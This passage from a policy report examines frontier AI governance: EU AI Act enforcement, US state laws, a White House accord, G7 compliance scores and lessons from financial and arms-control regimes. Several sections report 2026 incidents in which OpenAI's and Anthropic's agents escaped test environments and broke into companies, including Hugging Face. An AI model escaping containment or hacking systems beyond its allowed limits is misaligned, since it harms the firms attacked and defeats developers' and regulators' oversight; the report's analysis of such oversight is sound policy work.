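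Agenda time also brought the discussion closer to the decisions that matter. The leaders in June had talked mainly about access, while the ministers in October talked about what developers could do before release and about unintended incidents. If the members return to the subject, their officials can start from the October discussion.

The chair's statement contains no request that a developer could refuse. France could have asked developers to report every escape from a test within a fixed number of hours, to let outsiders check how they isolate their agents, or to hold back a model that had exceeded its limits. The American veto does not explain the omission, because France was writing in its own name. Altman and Amodei had told the Security Council four weeks earlier that incident disclosure should improve, so the ministers could have asked both men to start with their own companies.

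## Binding law among G7 members

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had already put formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic when the G7 digital ministers discussed on 20 October 2026 what developers could do before releasing a model. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. The Act applies directly in France, Germany and Italy. It is the clearest example in the G7 of a law that lets a public authority restrict or recall a frontier model because it is dangerous. The US government stopped two models in June, but had to use export rules written for other purposes.

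### Which models the EU covers

The strictest duties in the Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights in the EU. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting them.

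The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. An efficiently trained model could be very good at hacking and still fall below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate such a model itself. The measure's advantage is that developers know the figure early. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which may be months before its release.

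The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American companies, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). It can avoid these obligations by keeping its model out of the EU, but it then gives up sales there.

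Internal use is a harder case. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market when its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or puts into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. A developer that uses its most capable model in a Paris office therefore can't treat it as unreleased, but the Act may well not apply if only staff in San Francisco use the model.

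### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four main duties for developers of these models, all in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on safety and security.

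| Duty in Article 55 | What a developer does under the code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for hacking, for loss of control and for harmful manipulation; brings in independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Defines levels of risk in advance, adds safeguards, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
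| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Sends a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Sets a security goal and guards the weights against thieves and insiders |

Suppose a company is training a model that might be able to break into corporate networks. It notifies the Commission and writes a safety framework that sets a measurable limit on acceptable hacking ability. It tests the model and lets outside specialists try to bypass its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, it must add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. If it decides to release the model, it sends a report with the results and its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

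Most of this resembles the Seoul pledge, and the company still chooses the criteria. Unlike the pledge, the Act gives an official at the AI Office the job of reading the company's reasoning and the power to demand the evidence. But the company can release the model without the official's permission, so a dangerous model could still reach customers before the AI Office finishes reading.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove by other means that they meet them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

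xAI, Amazon and Mistral were all missing from the second round of Hiroshima reports, yet all three signed the European chapter. The likeliest reason is that signing gives them an easier way to satisfy a law that applies to them anyway.

### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these are still the Office's "first tool of choice", and it can use its new powers when dialogue is not enough.

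The European Commission can now require documents and demand access to a model to run its own evaluation. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million. The 15 million euro figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below 500 million.

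The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the rules for using these powers. It covers how a developer must give access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

In the spring, the Commission had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, and its spokesperson said it would ensure it got access, if needed, once the powers began in August, IAPP reported. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

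Staffing may be the tighter limit on the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the powers took effect, reported that the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 more people would start monitoring AI companies. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

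### The first case: agents that escaped from tests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

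JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about the summer's hacking incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office thought these insufficient. Among other things, the Commission was asking whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

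KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the answers, and it had fined neither company.

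The case may fail because of how the Act defines general-purpose AI models. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so lawyers argue that the Act does not cover laboratory tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

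The definition offers little support for the official's reading, since an escape does not place a model on the market. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the model was already on the European market, or went on sale there later, the Commission could ask whether the company had taken the danger of an escape seriously enough. Bloomberg's sources also describe the possible breach as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the Act will cover the release of a model but not an accident before release.

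A fine would also have political consequences. Both companies are American, and Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. France, Germany and Italy take part through the EU's signature. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025 no G7 member had ratified it, and it was not in force.

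A country that ratified the convention would still have to decide how to treat companies such as OpenAI or Mistral. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party formally declares whether it will apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with governments, including that of the United States, that did not want the treaty to cover companies automatically. One party could therefore pass a strict law for developers while another cited a voluntary programme as its measure.

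The convention covers release only briefly because its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is meant for cases such as a welfare office that refuses benefits by algorithm, where a person needs an explanation and a way to complain. Parties should require tests before an AI system's first use "where appropriate", but the convention lists no dangerous capabilities and sets no threshold for withholding a model. Research on systems that are not yet available is mostly exempt, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties will review progress but cannot penalise developers.

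### American states and the White House

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier developers, but Congress has passed no comparable national law. California's took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, including a summary of their risk assessments. Google's month-long delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break this rule today.

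Each company, not the state, sets the thresholds in its framework. A company can weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so xAI could still drop a threshold after exceeding it. But a company now breaks the law if it releases a model in breach of its current framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California has in effect made the Seoul promise enforceable while the company keeps it published on its website.

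Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

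New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and this ban disappeared. It was the nearest any American state had come to a legal duty to withhold a model.

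The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress or a court sets them aside. The companies' complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable and grows stronger as more states pass laws. But a federal law that only cancelled the state laws would leave developers with no comparable duties in the United States.

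The federal alternative so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court will enforce it. An external auditor could still make a difference, because the Hiroshima scheme has no auditor and Meta and xAI have not joined it. If a company included the audit in the framework it publishes in California, the state could hold the company to it.

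| Instrument | Who must do what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers evaluate, mitigate, report and secure | AI Office | Fine; restriction or recall of the model |
| Council of Europe convention | States address AI's risks to human rights and democracy | National bodies; conference of the parties | For a developer, only what national law provides |
| California statute | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
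| White House accord | Six companies accept controls and an audit | The auditor; a presidential appointee | No legal penalty |

The other three G7 members have fewer binding rules. Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate and advise companies but contains no penalties. Britain has no statute on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, leaving the country without a law on frontier developers.

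### The case for a treaty among allies

A treaty could put the same duty on every frontier developer in the countries that joined, such as passing an independent test before release. It would be smaller than the UN-backed institution that the Call for Control mentions. Its supporters can argue that a few companies build the most dangerous models, mostly on allied territory, and that all the allies are exposed if one of these models does harm. They can add that the allies together control the markets and chips these companies need, and could therefore enforce a common rule.

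The strongest part of the argument is that few companies are involved. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and more money than most firms can raise, so a government can list the developers it has to regulate. But this advantage will not last for any given level of ability. Training a model of the same quality gets cheaper every year, and once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can control how many people can run it.

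A G7 treaty would not include China, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could catch up if required tests delayed American releases. But a market rule would also cover Chinese companies when they sell to customers in allied countries, as the EU AI Act already does, and a test that takes a few weeks would be only a small disadvantage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out the break-ins disclosed in July, so a treaty without China would still have covered the developers responsible. It would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, and this gap would matter more as the required tests became longer and stricter.

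The US has less need of a treaty than its G7 allies do. The US government can often see a new model before its release, and in June it showed that it could have one switched off. A model trained in California can break into a German hospital's computers, but Germany can't inspect the laboratory that trained it. However, American banks and companies share software and networks with foreign ones, so an attack that starts with a weakly defended supplier abroad can reach companies in New York. This gives Washington a reason to want its allies well defended, though it is a weaker reason to let them help decide what OpenAI may release.

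Control of markets and chips depends even more on the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only one Dutch company can build, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is a G7 member. If the United States took part, the allies could deny chips to a developer that refused inspection. Without it, the other members would be threatening to deny American developers chips that an American company designs. They could still close their markets, but that would also cut off their own hospitals and power companies from the best models.

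Each part of the argument holds if the United States joins, but the last two are much weaker if it does not. Trump has ruled out international schemes of this kind. Supporters can answer that presidents change, and that his own officials have already intervened against one developer and asked others for early access. Having a draft ready when an American government wants one could save years, particularly after a serious accident. That is a good reason to prepare one now, though the allies would have no rule in the meantime.

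Even a willing US president would need the Senate's consent to a formal treaty. No G7 member had ratified the Council of Europe's convention more than a year after it opened, even though it imposes very few duties on companies. An executive agreement avoids the Senate, but the next president can usually leave it as easily as it was made, and it can't by itself put many new duties on private companies. Congress would have to pass a law in either case.

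Verification is less of an obstacle among allies than in arms control. Inspectors could repeat a developer's tests if they had the model, and a country could offer the others powers like the Commission's to demand access and question staff. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers also make it hard to hide a large project for long in these countries. Secret internal use is harder to detect, because a model that a company runs only for its own researchers looks much like any other program from outside the data centre. Inspectors also need tests they can trust. In the government institutes' last joint exercise, faults in the test environment affected at least 13 per cent of the failed hacking tasks.

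AI also changes faster than treaties do. A threshold written into a treaty in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer addresses a similar problem by letting its parties tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could likewise put its thresholds in an annex for a technical body to update, much as the Commission can amend the European threshold. Parliaments may hesitate to hand over that much power. An escape from a test environment also shows that the kind of duty sometimes needs to change, as well as the number.

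### Aligned laws and shared tests

Governments can get part of the same result without a treaty by passing similar national laws, as many did with the minimum tax on multinationals, or by keeping their different laws and accepting each other's tests. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, after spending years assessing each other's inspectors.

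| | What governments do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Accept a common duty and let others check that they enforce it | American consent, ratification, access for inspectors and a way to update thresholds |
| Aligned national laws | Each puts a similar duty on developers that sell in its market | A majority in each parliament, similar definitions, and markets large enough that developers will not leave |
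| Mutual recognition of tests | Each accepts evaluations done by the others' institutes | Reliable common methods, trust between institutes, permission to share results, and a legal duty for the test to satisfy |

Aligned laws are the strongest option without the United States, because the EU has already shown that a market rule can cover American companies. If Britain, Japan and Canada adopted duties close to Article 55, a developer that wanted to avoid them would have to give up most of the G7 outside its home market. But each country can loosen its law when a developer threatens to delay a product there, and none has promised the others not to. A treaty would make it harder for a country to do this quietly.

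Recognising each other's tests requires the least political agreement. The Commission could accept a British evaluation of a model's hacking ability as evidence under Article 55. This would save developers time and give them a reason other than goodwill to let Britain's institute test their models, something the institute has lacked since Bletchley. But recognition can't create a duty to be tested, so if two countries both rely on voluntary access, a shared test has no more legal effect than separate ones.

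Tests of hacking ability are a sensible place to start, since the institutes have already run them together and know what went wrong. Neither the EU's law nor California's sets a score above which a developer must hold a model back, so the governments would still have to agree on one.

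## How far earlier G7 promises were kept

Treaties, aligned laws and shared tests all depend on governments carrying out at home what they promised one another. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored the G7 every year since 1996 on how well it keeps such promises. At least four older arrangements that the G7 began or pushed for changed what companies did, even though none started as a treaty.

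### How the scores work

The G7 Research Group selects some of the commitments from each summit and checks what every member did about them before the next one. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out the scale. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failing to act. It also gets 0 if something outside the executive branch, such as a parliament, hinders compliance, and −1 if the researchers find no evidence of compliance after an exhaustive search. They average the members' scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

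Suppose the leaders had promised to open national channels for reporting AI incidents. Within the year, five of the eight members (the European Union counts as one) open a channel, two are still drafting the rules, and one does nothing. The scores add up to 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, so the average is 4 / 8 = 0.5. The G7's score is therefore (0.5 + 1) / 2 × 100 = 75 per cent, although only five of the eight members (62.5 per cent) have kept the promise. If all eight had started work and none had finished, the score would be 50 per cent.

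### The figures for AI

On 16 June 2026, the day before the lunch at Évian, Kirton put compliance with the G7's AI and quantum commitments of 2018 and 2025 at 74 per cent, and at 76 per cent for the United States. He put compliance with the Kananaskis digital commitments alone at 91 per cent, and at 84 per cent for the United States.

He does not list the commitments behind the 74 per cent, so nobody can recalculate it from his article. *G7 France*, a collection of essays on the Évian summit, puts the G7's average on all subjects slightly higher, at 78 per cent.

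The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored compliance with 20 of the summit's 148 commitments for the year to 1 June 2026. Six of the 20 were digital commitments.

| Digital commitment | Average of all members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Close digital divides with developing countries | +0.88 | +1 |
| Help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI | +0.75 | 0 |
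| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | +1 |
| Adopt security that quantum computers cannot break | +0.75 | +1 |
| Train workers for the quantum sector | +0.75 | 0 |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | +1 |
| Average | +0.81 (91%) | +0.67 (83–84%) |

Kirton's figures therefore match the report, apart from a rounding difference for the United States. But the 91 per cent figure covers only six of the 70 digital commitments that Kirton counts from the summit. Three of the six are about quantum technology, and only two mention AI. Compliance with those two averaged 88 per cent overall and 75 per cent for the United States. None of the 20 commitments in the report concerns how a developer tests or releases a frontier model.

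The 20 commitments scored 80 per cent, below the 92 per cent for the 2024 summit and the 96 per cent for the 2023 Hiroshima summit. One of the low American scores is questionable. The researchers gave the United States −1 on the promise to explore "all options to maximize pressure on Russia". The wording comes from Canada's chair's summary rather than a joint statement, but the manual defines a commitment as something the members agreed to collectively. Without this item, the American average on all subjects would rise from 73 to 76 per cent.

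### What the scores leave out

Some of the highest marks were for promises that required little. Every member got +1 for continuing to work with developing countries on infrastructure, and for being "determined to enhance border management", which most of them already wanted to do. The lowest mark, 31 per cent, was for a promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that would set a minimum threshold for the market. No member had fully complied a year later, and France, Germany and Japan got −1. This is only one commitment, but of the 20 it is the most similar to a common testing standard for AI, because the governments had to agree on specific criteria and finish a document.

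The G7's record on energy suggests a different pattern. Kokotsis reports in *G7 France* that members had 86 per cent compliance with ambitious, highly binding energy commitments and 81 per cent with less binding ones. The gap is small, though, and the manual for classifying commitments ranks how binding they are by their verbs, with "will" near the top and "reaffirm" near the bottom, so a promise that is easy to keep can still rank as highly binding.

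The scores also don't show that a summit caused a government to act. A government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get full marks. The Global Governance Program counts an official's public reaffirmation of a promise as compliant action, though as the weakest form.

The more serious limitation for developers' promises is that the researchers score governments. The manual has a separate category for companies and other private bodies that respond to a summit, but these percentages exclude it. If the G7 leaders promised to promote the Hiroshima code, a government could earn +1 by holding workshops about it, even if every developer in the country kept releasing untested models. Under the manual, phrases such as "urge" and "call on" do not normally count as commitments, so an appeal to companies usually gets no score.

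### Four arrangements that reached companies

In each of the following cases, governments made the promises, and national authorities already had power over the companies or soon gained it.

| Arrangement | Who promised what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Governments: to restrict exports of missile technology | National licensing offices | For an exporter, criminal penalties; for a government, criticism |
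| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | Governments: to pass and enforce rules against money laundering | Assessors from other countries | For a bank, national penalties; for a country, public listing |
| Financial Stability Forum, 1999; Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Financial authorities: to apply common standards | National supervisors; reviews by other members | For a bank, orders, fines or loss of its licence; for a government, criticism |
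| Minimum corporate tax, 2021 | Governments: to tax large groups at 15 per cent, or let others do so | Tax authorities | For a company, a tax bill and penalties; for a country that stays out, others may collect the tax |

### Missiles and national licences

The G7 governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 to make it harder for other countries to build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It consists of export guidelines and a list of the equipment they cover. Members should almost always refuse to export equipment in the strictest category, which includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They decide case by case whether to export many smaller parts.

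Each member wrote the list into its own export law. A German manufacturer must apply to a German office for a licence to sell a rocket engine abroad, and the office looks at the buyer and the likely use. Shipping the engine without a licence is a crime in Germany, even though the manufacturer never promised the G7 anything. Members also tell one another about refusals, so a buyer Germany has turned down cannot simply go to an Italian manufacturer.

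The Missile Technology Control Regime probably helped end Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, using parts and expertise from European firms. Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s under strong American pressure and joined the regime in 1993. The controls were much less effective against suppliers outside the regime. North Korea sold missiles to Iran and helped Pakistan build its own, and China, which has never been a member, also supplied Pakistan.

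Members can also loosen the guidelines. In 2020 the United States could not get the other members to agree to relax the rules on large drones, so it announced it would put the slower ones in the more lenient category.

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 used the same kind of law, which controls foreign access to a product but not its release at home. For missiles, officials could also apply a list with ranges and weights, but no G7 text contains a comparable figure for what an AI model can do.

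### Money laundering and the public list

The G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989. A year later it published 40 recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious payments. These are not binding law either, but countries put them into national law, and assessors from other countries then visit, interview officials and banks, and publish a report.

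A country with serious weaknesses usually has about a year to correct them before the FATF puts it on a public list. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to an improvement plan, and the "black list" is for those the FATF considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran. Foreign banks examine payments to and from a listed country more closely, or refuse them. Businesses there face higher costs and delays, which gives them a reason to press their government for better laws.

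Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* cites the FATF as proof that nominally voluntary standards can have force, since non-compliance "meant blacklisting in the financial markets", and argues that any AI standard needs comparable enforcement. The FATF's record supports the argument for small and medium-sized economies, but hardly for the largest. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who really owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The FATF has never put the United States on its blacklist or grey list. Its members also decide by consensus, and although they suspended Russia in 2023 after its invasion of Ukraine, they could not agree to blacklist it.

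Better laws have not always led to better results. The FATF now rates a country's laws separately from their effect, and many countries score much higher on their laws. A government can pass a good law on reporting suspicious payments and then understaff the police unit that reads the reports. An AI peer review that checked only whether countries had a testing law would miss the same problem.

Assessors could apply one part of this method to AI by checking whether a country's regulator had really examined its developers' tests, which no G7 text requires today. But listing a country works because foreign banks can stop doing business there without losing much. Few G7 hospitals or banks would stop using American models because a panel had listed the United States.

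### Banks and their supervisors

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and the authorities that supervise banks and markets. They exchanged information and wrote recommendations. The forum did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, even though its members included the supervisors of many of the banks that nearly collapsed. In 2009 the G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more member countries and a stronger mandate.

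The FSB still cannot give a bank an order, but every year since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It draws up the list with the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, using measures such as a bank's size and its links to other banks. A bank on the list has to hold extra capital, meaning more shareholders' money to absorb losses. If it refuses, its national supervisor can stop it from paying dividends or, in the end, take away its licence.

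Here too, the strongest pressure on a bank comes from national supervisors, whose powers existed before the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB made the supervisors' demands more alike, so a bank had less to gain from moving its business to a lenient country.

The arrangement has failed in at least two ways since 2009. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list and had a plan for an orderly failure, but when it ran into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government instead arranged a publicly supported takeover by a rival. Governments have also been slow to apply the last part of the Basel III capital standards. The United States missed the agreed date of January 2023, and Britain and the European Union later postponed some of their own rules, partly because they did not want their banks to face stricter requirements than American ones. Several AI developers included the same reasoning about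 competitors in their safety frameworks.

### The minimum tax and the American carve-out

G7 finance ministers agreed in June 2021 to support a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational groups. In October 2021, more than 130 countries and jurisdictions accepted the idea through a forum run by the OECD. Each country that wanted to apply it then had to change its own tax law.

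The designers expected some countries to stay out. Suppose a group earns 100 million euros in a country that taxes the profit at 5 per cent. Leaving deductions aside, the group pays 5 million there, 10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum. If that country does not collect the difference, the group's home country can. If the home country has no such law, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backup rule. A government that refuses to join therefore cannot protect its companies from the tax, and loses revenue to governments that did join.

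The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada passed laws for the minimum tax. The United States did not, so the backup rule would have applied to American groups. President Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries that used such rules against American firms. In late June 2025, shortly after the Kananaskis summit, the other G7 members agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from both the home-country rule and the backup rule, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

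*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff, says that the minimum tax effort "unravelled" when Trump withdrew. This slightly overstates the damage, since many countries still collect the tax from non-American groups, and American groups must still pay it on profits in countries that have adopted a domestic top-up. But an American threat ended the part of the tax that was designed to work without American consent.

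The tax case is a warning for governments that hope to regulate AI through aligned national laws. A market rule can legally cover American developers, as the EU AI Act does, but the United States can make it expensive to enforce. On tax, the other G7 members had a majority signed up, finished laws and a backup rule, and they still gave way within about five months of Trump's return to office.

### The Financial Stability Board as a model for AI

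After the lunch at Évian, an OpenAI official said Mark Carney had compared an AI forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The idea has since become Canadian policy, and Carney made the comparison publicly in September. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. By 3 December, Solomon was calling the need for the board more urgent, but he would not say whether governments had agreed to create it (Karadeglija 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*).

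Canadian leaders have described the board in two rather different ways. In September Solomon said it would evaluate models before their release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they should do. The FSB, by contrast, leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. Carney's description in November was closer to the FSB. He told reporters in Shenzhen that international cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways of monitoring AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*.

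#### Supervisors

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and supervisors in most G7 countries had been inspecting banks for decades when the forum began in 1999. No G7 country requires AI developers to hold a general licence to train or release a model. The EU's AI Office is the closest to a supervisor, but it does not give permission in advance.

A recent US executive order lets agencies evaluate frontier models before release under a voluntary scheme. It gives the government no authority to block a release, according to Realitatea Financiară's *Şeful Băncii Angliei avertizează G20*.

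Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, warned finance ministers about frontier AI in August in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey 2026). He wrote that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*. Without national supervisors, a technology stability board could publish a good standard that nobody had the power to apply to OpenAI.

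Governments could create such supervisors. The testing institutes already employ people who can examine a model, and a parliament could give an institute the right to demand access and the power to delay a release. The institute would also need a much larger budget. On 3 December, Solomon announced Canada's latest grant to its AI Safety Institute, $2 million for research on cyber defence. The harder problem is that even a powerful supervisor in Ottawa or Tokyo could not inspect laboratories in California.

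#### Shared data

Banks report their loans, debts and capital in similar formats, and central banks have pooled figures on international lending since the 1970s. Supervisors can therefore compare a French bank with a Japanese one. They also have a common ratio, capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, although banks have often found ways to make it look better.

AI has no equivalent of the bank capital ratio. Developers rate their models on different scales, and even the government institutes have struggled to measure hacking ability reliably. Test results may also be out of date as soon as a developer gives the model a new tool, whereas a bank's capital figure stays useful for months.

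This is still the condition that governments could meet soonest. They could agree on one form for incident reports, require developers to complete it, and share the reports confidentially, as bank supervisors do with sensitive information. They would not first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The financial authorities also lacked complete data when they founded the FSB. The crisis had shown that they often could not tell which banks owed money to which, and the G20 began a programme in 2009 to fill those gaps.

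A system limited to the G7 would leave out Chinese developers. China belongs to the FSB, and Bailey said in November that testing models before and after release needs more international cooperation, especially with China (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Carney has raised the subject with President Xi. A board that included China would cover more developers, but governments would probably share less with it about how a model breaks into networks.

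#### A crisis already suffered

The FSB's history suggests that G7 governments commit to more when a crisis hurts their own countries. After the Asian crisis, which mostly hurt countries outside the G7, they created a forum for discussion. In 2008 they had to rescue banks in New York, London and Frankfurt, and they then accepted common capital rules that their own banks disliked.

The AI incidents of 2026 have not had comparable effects. OpenAI's agents broke into a company and caused alarm, but they did not stop payments or close hospitals. Karadeglija reported that an apparent cyberattack on Canadian government systems in late November affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. Solomon said AI-enabled attacks were happening often but gave no details of the investigation, so it is not known whether this one involved AI.

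Nobody would want to create this condition on purpose. Exercises like those the G7 finance ministers plan can show officials where their procedures would fail, and a public account of a narrow escape can persuade some legislators. But governments overruled their banks after 2008 in large part because voters' savings were at risk, and neither an exercise nor a public account creates that risk. A serious AI accident might also do damage that no later rule could repair, for example if the model's weights were already public.

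#### What the existing board can do

The FSB already works on how banks use AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes twelve recommended practices, published on 15 October, for financial institutions that adopt AI. They include guidance on the board's responsibility and on how a bank should assess the risks of each use. The FSB had to withdraw its July advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. Bailey has also asked institutions to build backup systems completely separate from their main networks, according to Realitatea Financiară.

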